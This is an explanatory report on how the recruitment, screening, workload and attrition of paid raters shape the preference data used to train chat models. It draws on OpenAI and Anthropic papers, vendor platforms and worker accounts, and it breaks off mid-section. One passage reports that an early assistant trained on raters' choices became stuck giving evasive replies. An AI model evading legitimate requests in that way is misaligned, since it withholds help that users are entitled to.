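# Who Stays to Rate: Selection Among Annotators and Its Effect on Preference Data

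## What are preference data, and who produces them?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Developers of chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, collect these records in bulk and train the models on them to give more of the kind of answer that people preferred. Most of the people who judge the answers are paid, and they are called annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or, more generally, raters. Companies recruit raters, test them, give some more work than others and drop some, and raters also quit, so the people who supply most of the judgments may differ from the people who joined. If they also judge differently, the model learns different preferences from the ones its developer thought it was collecting.

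### From one choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and prejudice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant remedy. RLHF begins with people comparing a model's responses.

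Suppose a user asks what to do about a landlord who will not return a deposit, and the model produces two answers. One sets out the legal steps and tells the tenant to send a formal letter today. The other suggests a friendly phone call and mentions the law only in the last line. Neither contains a mistake. A rater reads both and marks which is better and by how much, often on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce this mark to which answer was preferred before training, and the preferred answer need not be good or even correct, only better than the alternative. The rater's choice here reflects both some knowledge of tenancy disputes and a taste for firmness or tact, and the record does not separate the two.

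Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Where several raters judged the same pair, developers combine their votes, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the choices, so the raters matter just as much.

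A chat model learns to do what its raters reward, whether or not the developer intended it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an early example in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its raters tended to favour evasive replies to objectionable requests, and the assistant trained on their choices could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation.

Developers usually buy this work from vendors, and they buy it repeatedly because the most useful comparisons pair answers from the current version of the model, or a closely related one. Old data become less useful as the model changes. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about half a million dollars, as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early batches are used to settle the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of them than of the later ones.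 Repeated collection gives changes in the group of raters many chances to affect the data. It also seems likely, though Lambert does not discuss it, that raters who leave in the first weeks have more of their work discarded than those who stay.

### Where raters work

The oldest kind of workplace is the open crowdsourcing platform, where buyers post small tasks and registered workers choose which to do. Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, was the best known. Its workers labelled data, transcribed recordings and answered surveys for a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon's documentation put their number at more than 500,000 in 190 countries, though nobody has published a recent count. The platform shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk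 is no longer available* (2026). Academic research on crowdworkers relied heavily on it, so much of what the field knows about them describes a platform that no longer exists. Prolific, which built its business on recruiting research participants, still operates and also recruits people for model training.

Much of the money has moved to vendors that keep pools of vetted contractors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI with its platform Outlier, and several smaller firms. Mercor claims more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network, and Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The experts write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer, and they still rank answers too. A cardiologist on Outlier, for example, devises difficult heart cases,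 reviews the reports a model writes about them and ranks its responses.

Pay varies widely by credential and country. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), drawing on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, lists Outlier's maximum advertised hourly pay as 180 dollars for doctors in the United States, 12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and 7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* puts pay for a general task, reviewing AI-generated search results, at about 50 dollars an hour.

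Outsourcing firms, which employ data workers in offices, take on more repetitive work. Ankers-Brailsford reports in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* that technology companies use both these firms and online platforms for tasks that need no training in engineering or data science. As of 2026, developers say very little about how much preference comparison, as opposed to simpler labelling, these offices do. That information would be useful because employees on a shift have quite different reasons to stay from contractors who choose when to log in.

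### How a person gets into the data, or fails to

Survey researchers have spent decades studying who answers surveys, and they have terms for the stages of selection. Coverage concerns the people a survey's list could reach, sampling concerns which of them the researcher picks, and nonresponse concerns those who are picked but refuse or give up partway. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply the first two to labelling, as "missing annotators" and the choice of which annotators to employ. The same framework can describe the whole process by which someone becomes a regular rater.

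| Point of selection | What can keep a person's judgments out | Nearest survey term |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the work | The vendor does not recruit in their country, language or profession | Coverage |
| Applying | They distrust the advert, or have a better job | Nonresponse |
| Passing the screening | They fail an interview, a test or a background check | Sampling |
| Getting tasks | No open project needs their skills | Sampling |
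| Doing many tasks or few | They have little time, or work slowly | No close equivalent |
| Staying or leaving | They quit, or the vendor closes their account | Nonresponse over time (attrition) |

Preference annotation resembles a survey only loosely. In a probability sample, the researcher selects people and knows each person's chance of selection, whereas raters mostly select themselves, as people do for opt-in web surveys. Each survey respondent also fills in one questionnaire, while one rater may judge ten pairs and another two thousand. A rater's participation weight is the share of all labels that the rater supplies. In a dataset of 10,000 judgments, the second rater's weight is 20 per cent. A pool with a balanced mix of people can therefore still produce a dataset in which some groups supply a disproportionate share of the labels.

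One worker's story covers nearly every row of the table. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) retells in Chinese *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that follows a content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She found Mercor through a LinkedIn advert, took the AI-run video interview for a scam and closed the page. Weeks later, still out of work and short of money, she did the interview, and after a further wait she accepted a contract, a background check and monitoring software. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor then announced that it was over. Someone with a steady job would probably never have returned after closing the page, so financial need had helped to select the pool before any test did.

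Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, and rejected applicants with doctorates say they can see no pattern in who gets in. On one project that Bianet describes, the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for overruns while the workforce tripled. Under such conditions, quick workers supply more of the labels. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, writes in Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. A platform can also lose its workers in whole countries at once, as when Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, closed its operations in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024.

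These journalists' cases and companies' own claims show that each kind of selection happens, but they don't measure its effect on labels. Selection causes bias only if a person's propensity to take part correlates with the answers they give, a condition Eckman and colleagues take from survey theory. A survey about leisure, for example, will be biased if people with free time are the most likely to fill it in. Losing slow typists from a pool of raters biases the labels only if slow typists prefer different answers.

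### Different people, or changed minds

An average rating can change because different people are rating (composition change) or because the same people rate differently (within-rater change). Suppose twelve diners score a canteen's curry from one to five. Six dislike chilli and give it 2, and six like chilli and give it 4, so the average is 3. A month later the average is 3.5. Four of the diners who dislike chilli may have stopped eating there, which leaves two scores of 2 and six of 4. Or all twelve may still come, and six of them have grown used to the heat and raised their scores by a point. The cook can't tell which happened from the average alone, but can by checking which diner gave each score.

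Raters change their standards for reasons such as practice, fatigue or new instructions. *Constitutional AI* reported harmlessness scores that were closer together than in earlier work, and suggested that this may be because its guidelines now asked raters to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. A shift of that kind is not evidence of which raters stayed.

Whether a change in composition is an error depends on whom the scores are meant to reflect. If the cook wants to please the people who eat in the canteen, 3.5 is the right number, but it is too high if the cook wants to please the whole office, because the average should then include the four with sandwiches. The group whose judgments the data are meant to reflect is the reference population. When who takes part causes the data to differ from that group's judgments, the difference is a selection effect. Eckman and colleagues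 asked their students what the "target population" for data labelling is. Research they cite found that crowdworkers were younger, better educated and poorer than the general population. That is a skew relative to all adults, but it might be much smaller relative to the users of a particular chatbot.

Coyne finds that developers seldom make explicit whether raters extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or speak for the public. Choosing among these roles can be awkward in practice. Katya's next job was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, partly on whether the tone was suitable, and many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. The raters, the users and the client could each have a different view of what tone was suitable.

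### How much of training still depends on human raters

Developers still use human judgments, though other sources of feedback have taken over part of the work. Nobody outside the companies knows how large a part. Lambert states that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new projects leave out human data because it is expensive and difficult to collect.

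*Constitutional AI* set the standard form of AI feedback. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harm and had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them. They then had a model choose between pairs of answers, as a human rater would. They used no human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on the mixture. The model that wrote the critiques had also been trained on human raters' views of what was helpful, and raters compared the finished models in some 18,000 further judgments.

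Developers still combine human and AI feedback. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, notes that this model was trained on both. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says that it aimed the later stages of training at the values in a written constitution, and that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning, along with synthetic data and, where terms allow, conversations on which users pressed a feedback button. Those users are unpaid and decide for themselves whether to give feedback, which creates a separate selection problem. Outsiders have less information about some other models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register kept by the Dublin research group AIAL, lists models from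 OpenAI, Google and others, and one from Anthropic, for which the group could find no such summary.

Tasks that a program can check need raters least. A program can confirm that code runs, that a sum is correct, or that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, and then label the better answer, so the label hardly depends on anyone's values. Most human activities, such as writing an advertisement or a financial analysis, have no such test, so developers pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. On Katya's first project, for example, several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal replies, and the criteria that made those replies ideal. A rubric moves the human judgment to an earlier step. If a contractor decides that a good reply to the tenant must mention the formal letter, that decision applies to every answer later graded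 against the rubric, and the contractors who write the most rubrics make more of these decisions than anyone else.

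## How do companies choose, keep and drop raters?

The fullest accounts of how developers pick raters date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described the raters behind an early assistant. Both accounts are now dated, and one of the two workforces came largely from Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists. They are still useful because the two companies decided whose judgments to use in very different ways, and developers have published little as detailed since.

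### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI had begun to hire and train its own raters by 2020. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it built a website that gave each rater a separate profile, so that researchers could send different comparisons to different people. An employer with that tool controls part of each rater's participation weight.

OpenAI used a more elaborate version of the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Some of the requests they would handle touched on controversial subjects, so OpenAI wanted people who could spot harmful answers and were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. It could not hire by demographic group for legal reasons, and used a screening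 test instead.

The screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in material that the researchers had already labelled, and OpenAI measured how often their labels matched the researchers'. Candidates also ranked several model answers to the same request, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers'. They wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7. They also stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75 per cent on the two agreement measures and 6 out of 7 on the writing, then made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

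Half of the test therefore measured agreement with the people who ran the project. An applicant may disagree with an answer key because they were careless, or because they read carefully and have different taste. If the researchers had ranked the firm answer to the tenant above the tactful one, an applicant who prefers tact would get the same score as one who picked the tactful answer without reading either.

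### What a pass mark does to a pool

A small invented example shows how strongly such a test can select. Suppose that it has 50 items and a pass mark of 38, the first whole number above 75 per cent. Some applicants agree with the key on 80 per cent of items and others on 70 per cent, and each item is an independent draw. If *p* is an applicant's rate of agreement and *k* the number of items on which they match the key, then

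P(pass) = Σ C(50, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*), summed from *k* = 38 to *k* = 50.

The formula gives applicants at 80 per cent about a 0.81 chance of getting in, and those at 70 per cent about a 0.22 chance. Out of 500 applicants of each type, about 407 of the first and 111 of the second get in, so the first type makes up half of the applicants but about 79 per cent of the raters.

A ten-point difference in agreement produces a ratio of nearly four to one because the pass mark falls between the two average scores, 40 and 35. If everyone must also pass a second 50-item test, at the same rates of agreement, about 66 per cent of the first type and 5 per cent of the second pass both, which raises the ratio in the pool to about 93 to 7. OpenAI measured agreement twice, but with soft cutoffs, so the effect was presumably milder there.

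Screening out applicants who match the key only 70 per cent of the time does not harm the data if they are merely careless, since their labels would be noise. If they disagree with the key for a reason, screening removes their taste from the data, and whether that is legitimate depends on whom the raters are supposed to represent. Honest disagreement is common in this work. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed among themselves about 73 per cent of the time. An applicant who matched the key at that rate would usually fail the invented test. The real test items may have been more clear-cut than ordinary comparisons, which would have given a careful applicant a better chance.

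OpenAI checked whether its chosen raters were unusual by hiring a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and keeping their judgments out of the training data. These unscreened raters also greatly preferred the InstructGPT models to the older GPT-3, and they agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than the screened raters did. This is reassuring, but the comparison is coarse. InstructGPT followed instructions much more reliably than GPT-3, so people with quite different tastes could all have preferred it. Both groups also came through the same vendors, so the comparison could not reveal any skew from the vendors' own recruiting.

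In another experiment, OpenAI tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they weren't trained on. The researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the held-out raters 69.6 per cent of the time. So a reward model does learn something particular to its raters, but in this pool it added less than three percentage points of accuracy.

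### Anthropic's list of "select" workers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic invited US workers who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, a status for workers with a strong record. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic had also tried the general and international workforce, and judged the quality considerably lower from spot checks, without a systematic study.

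The researchers reviewed only the workers who had done the most work, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80 per cent of the data. Their average participation weight was thus about 4 per cent. The researchers checked whether these workers' conversations were sophisticated and varied, and used no measure of agreement. They conjectured that workers who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be better judges of an answer. They kept the good writers on a list of "select" workers throughout the project, and banned a small number of people for very poor work.

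The list grew to about 30 people, roughly half of them from Upwork. Anthropic regularly sent them high-priority tasks and talked with them every day in a shared chat channel. It sent tasks to the other Mechanical Turk workers less regularly, and mostly asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies. Selection therefore began with a worker's own appetite for the task, which brought the worker to the researchers' notice. Workers who then passed the review joined the list and received still more work.

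How raters were paid also affected how much they took part, and so largely determined which group's preferences the model would learn from. Mechanical Turk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour. The two groups of select workers were similar in size, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a week, four to nearly six times as many per person. Anthropic attributes this to their opting in to more work and having a reason to keep conversations quick.

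Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that they agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's method would have rejected workers for agreement that low, but Anthropic had some reason not to. When it had tried having workers review one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies gets harder as a conversation becomes more sophisticated. A cutoff on agreement could therefore have removed the workers who asked the model hard questions.

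Both companies surveyed their raters anonymously, and the results allow a rough comparison.

| Share of respondents | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (19 people) | Bai and colleagues, general workers (115) | Bai and colleagues, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
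| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The last two columns are the most useful, because they compare the people who received steady work with a wider pool on the same project. The select workers were younger, and more of them had degrees. None of the 28 select workers was 55 or over, compared with 18 of the 115 general workers. If Anthropic had drawn 28 people at random from all 143 respondents, the chance of getting nobody of that age would have been about 1.5 per cent. However, this calculation was made for the most striking row after seeing the data, and half of the select group came from a different platform, Upwork, so the gap may reflect who uses Upwork as much as whom Anthropic kept. A gap in age also doesn't show a gap in preferences, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can link its answers to the choices people made.

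The 19 raters who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey were mostly young and highly educated, and just over half identified as Southeast Asian. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. The 21 people who answered a similar survey for the earlier summarisation project were more likely to be white and American. Surveys of about 20 volunteers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the pool of raters behind OpenAI's preference data changed a good deal in two years. In the InstructGPT survey, 79 per cent strongly agreed that they were glad to have done the task, and about 90 per cent thought the pay was fair. However, about half the team did not respond, and satisfied raters may have been more likely to respond.

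Anthropic's pool of raters changed during the project. Bai and colleagues warn that they did not hold the distribution of workers fixed and that worker quality probably improved over time, which complicates the evaluation of their weekly retraining. When a set of model scores came out closer together than in an earlier experiment, they thought the main reason was a technical change in how the models produced text, but that different workers, or the same workers with higher expectations, might also have contributed. The published scores could not separate these last two effects, composition change and within-rater change.

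### What developers disclose now

Companies have disclosed much less with later releases. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) from five companies. He used each family's documents to answer ten questions, including one about how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (an account that meets the standards of open science).

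Only GPT, Claude and Llama were ever well documented, and their documentation dwindled or stopped after the early models. In OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found nothing about hiring raters. Meta described a fairly thorough assessment for Llama 2, with tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, questions on sensitive topics, and a check that candidates graded answers in line with its own criteria. Meta was describing people who wrote example answers, though, and it's unclear whether those who compared answers took the same tests. For the first Gemini, Google said it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", which may or may not include preference data. Chalkidis found no information about how raters were selected for Gemma and Qwen.

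In its statement for Claude 3, Anthropic says it works with several data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. The workers choose preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against criteria, and test the model adversarially. Anthropic published a similar statement for Claude 4, and its July 2026 description of crowd work for Claude Opus 5 lists much the same tasks. These descriptions show that people still choose between answers, but not how many people do so, how long they stay, or how unequally they share the work.

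Chalkidis allows for industrial secrecy, the obvious explanation for the decline he reports, but thinks other factors matter more. Companies now fill their reports with new capabilities, may have changed little in how they collect human feedback, and rely increasingly on feedback from AI. His review is a working paper by one author who did all the grading, and a reader could dispute individual grades. It also shows how easily this sort of information gets garbled, since it gives 53 per cent as the share of OpenAI's raters based in Southeast Asia when the survey figure was for ethnicity. But the decline is much too large to depend on such details.

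If vendors recruit and manage the raters, the developer may not know much about them either. OpenAI's researchers could compare 40 raters with a second group because they had hired both. A developer who buys labels from a platform would have to ask it for a record of who produced each label.

### Hiring and removal on expert platforms

Outsiders learn about selection on today's platforms from the companies' own claims and from workers' stories, which cover different things. The companies emphasize their scale and exclusiveness. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 科技迷M. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays its contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, which would come to about 133 dollars each if all 30,000 worked every day. Mercor also claims a network of more than 100,000 professionals,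 so perhaps three in ten of the people it advertises are at work in any given week.

Mercor's claim that it accepts 1 to 2 per cent of applicants is harder to interpret. If everyone in its network had been accepted at that rate, between 5 and 10 million people would have applied. It's more likely that the rate applies to particular projects, or that the network includes people who signed up but were never cleared for work. In either case, an acceptance rate shows what share of applicants a company turned away, but a researcher interested in values would also need to know how those people differed from the ones it accepted.

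Katya, the content marketer from the previous section, was interviewed by an AI called Melvin, which had a male voice and no face. She answered specific questions about her CV and found the interview odd but fairly pleasant. An automated interviewer can put every applicant through the same procedure, so any bias in it, such as towards a certain accent or a confident manner, would apply to all of them. Nobody has published a test of whether Mercor's interviewer has such biases.

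Her second project selected instead for people who were free at short notice and anxious about money. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the induction call was to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because her first project had vanished without warning, and she then worked until she had to sleep. Someone with small children to put to bed or a dinner to finish would probably have missed that call, however qualified they were. A vendor that staffs a project this way selects for these traits without intending to.

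Raters can also be screened by their colleagues. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe, pseudonymous) describes the writer's friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy who set problems for models on Outlier. He went through two hours of unpaid induction and an hour's webinar, and other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem and its answer. The advertised rate was 50 dollars an hour, but half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems at 25 dollars an hour, so someone who divided their time equally would average 37.50. If the model solved a problem too quickly, he earned nothing for the time he'd spent on it. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, but it shows a payment rule that selects for people who can reliably defeat the model, which is what the customer wants in a mathematics project. Peer approval is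 probably harmless in mathematics too, since an answer is right or wrong, but on questions of tone or tact it would let existing raters decide which newcomers judged correctly.

Raters can lose work after they are accepted. Time limits can tighten, as workers told Bianet; a project can end, as Katya's did; or a company can dismiss them, for instance for using AI tools to do the rating. Tighter time limits favour fast workers, whereas a cancelled project removes everyone on it, regardless of speed.

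AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The respondents work for contractors further down the supply chain. They earned a median of 15 dollars an hour, far below what experts can earn on Mercor, and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30 per cent received pay for this time. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance.

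More than half of the survey's respondents who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The time limit could change how people rate, since those who want to keep the job have a reason to judge quickly. It could also change who goes on rating, since those who insist on checking an answer may fall behind. The survey can't show how large either effect is. A union and an advocacy group ran it, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. It also covers data work more broadly than preference rating. For example, Kirn Gill II, one of the workers quoted, rates the quality of search results for Google products.

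### When a whole workforce goes at once

The filters described so far act on individuals or single projects. A client can also end its contract with a vendor, and then everyone who worked on it loses that work, however good their ratings were. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports one such case. On 16 April 2026, Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi, announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement. The workers had trained Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses.

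The reason for the decision is unconfirmed. A worker whom Arends calls Grace says managers blamed a February exposé in the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet about intimate footage captured by the glasses. She says Meta emptied the Nairobi team's task queues around midnight on the day it was published. Sama mentioned compliance with Kenyan employment law in its announcement, and neither company replied to Arends's questions. If Grace is right, the workers stopped contributing data some weeks before they lost their jobs, and employment records would date the change in the pool too late.

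Grace had worked at Sama for more than a decade and earned about 230 dollars a month before tax. She worked from ten at night to six in the morning, and Meta's software tracked her productivity and breaks. She had evidently passed years of individual selection by speed and attendance, but this didn't protect her when the contract ended, because the decision had nothing to do with anyone's performance in the office.

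Removing a group is therefore likely to affect data differently from screening. A screening test removes people for their answers, so it can skew the labels even if every applicant comes from the same town, whereas the loss of the Nairobi office removed people because of where they worked. That loss would skew preference data only to the extent that workers in Nairobi judged differently from the rest of the pool, but any skew would be abrupt because a whole country's workers would leave at once. The closure of Remotasks in three countries also removed workers by location. Arends does not describe the Sama staff as preference raters, so the case is evidence that such removals happen, and on what scale, but not that this one altered any model's preferences.

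The result also depends on who takes over the work. A client may drop the tasks, send them to another office in the same city, or move them to another continent. Large technology companies have many vendors to choose from. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that Arends cites, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. If a vendor in Manila takes over from one in Nairobi, all the raters change, even though their number and the weekly volume of labels may stay the same.

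## Who stays on annotation platforms, and who leaves?

Sama's layoff announcement gave a date for more than a thousand departures. On open platforms, workers usually leave by not logging in again, and nobody records whether they have quit, gone on holiday or found better tasks elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to infer departures from who turns up. The main studies followed people who were paid to answer surveys, label images or play games, mostly on Mechanical Turk. These people were not comparing chatbot answers, so preference raters may behave differently.

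### Counting a crowd that comes and goes

For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted the same survey on Mechanical Turk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. It took about 30 seconds and paid five cents, and each worker could answer only once in any 30 days. The survey covered gender, year of birth, marital status, household size, income and location. It drew 84,511 responses from 39,461 people, an average of just over two each.

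To estimate how many people used the platform and how fast they left, the researchers borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of a later catch carries marks, then the marked fish are presumably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. With *n*₁ animals in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated population is

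N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them had also answered in April. The formula gives 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,410 workers.

This calculation assumes that nobody leaves between the two catches. When the researchers compared 100,000 random pairs of 30-day periods, the estimate rose with the time between them, even when the second period stayed the same. The likely reason is that some marked workers had gone, which shrank the overlap and inflated the result. The researchers therefore added a term for survival. If workers leave at a constant rate λ, a share exp(−λ*t*) of them remains after *t* days, and the estimate becomes

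N = exp(−λ*t*) × *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The best-fitting rate corresponds to a half-life of 404 days, so about 47 per cent of workers leave within a year and 71 per cent within two. In the example, with about 60 days between the samples, the correction lowers 13,410 to roughly 12,100. The researchers' average for the whole period was about 12,000. The total stayed fairly stable because newcomers replaced the people who left, so a buyer who tracked only the size of the workforce would have missed the turnover.

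The half-life is an average that can hide large differences between workers. The model gives every worker the same chance of leaving on any day, however long ago they joined. A platform where most newcomers quit within a week and a small core stays for years could therefore have a similar half-life to one where everyone leaves at the same rate. The model also treats departure as permanent, although Keith, Tay and Harms (2017) point out in *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* that workers were free to leave and come back. Because the estimate is based on people who appeared in two samples, it mostly describes frequent workers. If they stayed longer than occasional workers, the half-life overstates how long the typical worker stayed.

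### A few people who are always there

Unequal activity distorts the count much more than departures do. Frequent workers tend to turn up in both samples, which swells the overlap and makes the crowd look small. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 1,000 workers answer every month, and that each of the other 900 has a one-in-ten chance of answering. About 190 people answer in any month, and about 109 of them will also answer in another. The simple formula then gives 190 × 190 / 109, or 331 workers, a third of the true number. In general, if *a* is a worker's propensity to take part, unequal activity multiplies the overlap by

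1 + Var(*a*) / E(*a*)²,

and the simple estimate is too low by the same factor. In the example the factor is about 3. For a very skewed distribution, Difallah and colleagues show that it can reach 20.

Their own data showed that participation was very uneven. If there had been 12,000 equally active workers, with about 3,000 answering each month, a typical worker would have answered about seven times in 28 months. Far more people answered only once than this would predict, and far more answered nearly every month. The researchers fitted a distribution that allows for differences in activity, and estimated that 78 per cent of the workers who could have answered the survey never did. The 39,461 people who answered would then be the remaining 22 per cent of about 178,800.

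That total covers everyone available at some point in the 28 months, and it depends on the assumed shape of a distribution that was mostly unobserved. Another method gave a lower bound of 97,579, and a third gave 125,000 to 130,000. All three estimates far exceed an earlier published estimate of 7,300 workers available for academic experiments, which left out the most active workers and assumed the rest were equally active.

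Multiplying 178,800 by the average propensity, about 1.4 per cent, gives roughly 2,450 workers. The researchers describe this as the number available at any given time. Each round in their model lasts about a month, so it may be easier to think of it as the number who would answer the survey in a typical month. The actual average was about 3,000. On either interpretation, the people working are a very small and unusually active part of the whole pool.

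### Which traits went with activity

The survey recorded who answered and how often, so Difallah and colleagues could test whether any trait was associated with frequent participation. Country mattered most, with the odds of taking part 1.46 times higher for workers in India. These workers made up about 16 per cent of the raw responses but probably only 10 to 14 per cent of the workforce. Older workers answered slightly more often and divorced workers slightly less. Gender, household income and household size had no detectable effect, and the analysis included more than 39,000 people, so it would probably have detected a large one.

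Even the traits that mattered predicted little about how often workers took part. The regression's pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, was 0.029, so two workers of the same age in the same country could still differ greatly. A buyer who balances a pool by age, gender and country would still have little idea who will do most of the work.

The result concerns people's willingness to answer a five-cent survey, not their values, and the researchers did not test which traits predicted a longer stay. Their measure also seems to mix how long people stayed with how often they answered. Someone who answered in five successive months and then quit would get about the same score as someone who stayed throughout and answered five times.

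The time of day also affected which workers responded. At 10 a.m. Universal Time about 45 per cent of respondents were in the United States, and at midnight about 90 per cent were. A buyer who posts a batch of comparisons at midnight and closes it once enough workers have responded could therefore get data almost entirely from the United States, even if no workers had left the international platform.

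There is no good reason to expect Mechanical Turk's half-life to hold on other platforms. On expert platforms such as Mercor, projects start and stop suddenly, so people probably leave in batches rather than at the constant rate that a half-life assumes.

### Leaving partway through a task

A worker can also stay on a platform but give up one kind of work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied the workers who had built a large collection of labelled images. Over nine months, 2,674 people wrote more than five million descriptions of parts of pictures. The most active fifth did 92 per cent of the tasks, and the figures for two related jobs were 91 and 89 per cent. The top 1 per cent of those writing descriptions, about 27 people, did roughly a quarter of the work. They averaged 5,455 tasks each, which would have taken around 45 eight-hour days.

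People who had done at least 100 tasks hardly changed in accuracy. On the description task, their accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 per cent. On another task, checking whether questions and answers fitted an image, they became about 25 per cent faster. These results are weaker evidence about how repetitive work affects annotators in general, because anyone whose accuracy would have dropped sharply from boredom could have quit before the hundredth task.

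The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, who judged whether a phrase correctly described part of an image. Each task contained 58 such judgments, including three attention checks with obvious answers, such as whether "A very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers randomly assigned workers a strict pass mark of 96 per cent on recent checks or a lenient one of 70 per cent. Half of each group could see their current score and the mark they had to reach.

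By the 50th task, under 10 per cent of the workers remained. Accuracy averaged between 93 and 95 per cent in all four groups. The pass mark and its visibility had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they did affect who kept working. Of the 267 people who could see a strict pass mark, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Among the 300 who could see the lenient one, nearly everyone kept going even after dropping below 70 per cent, and many brought their score back up.

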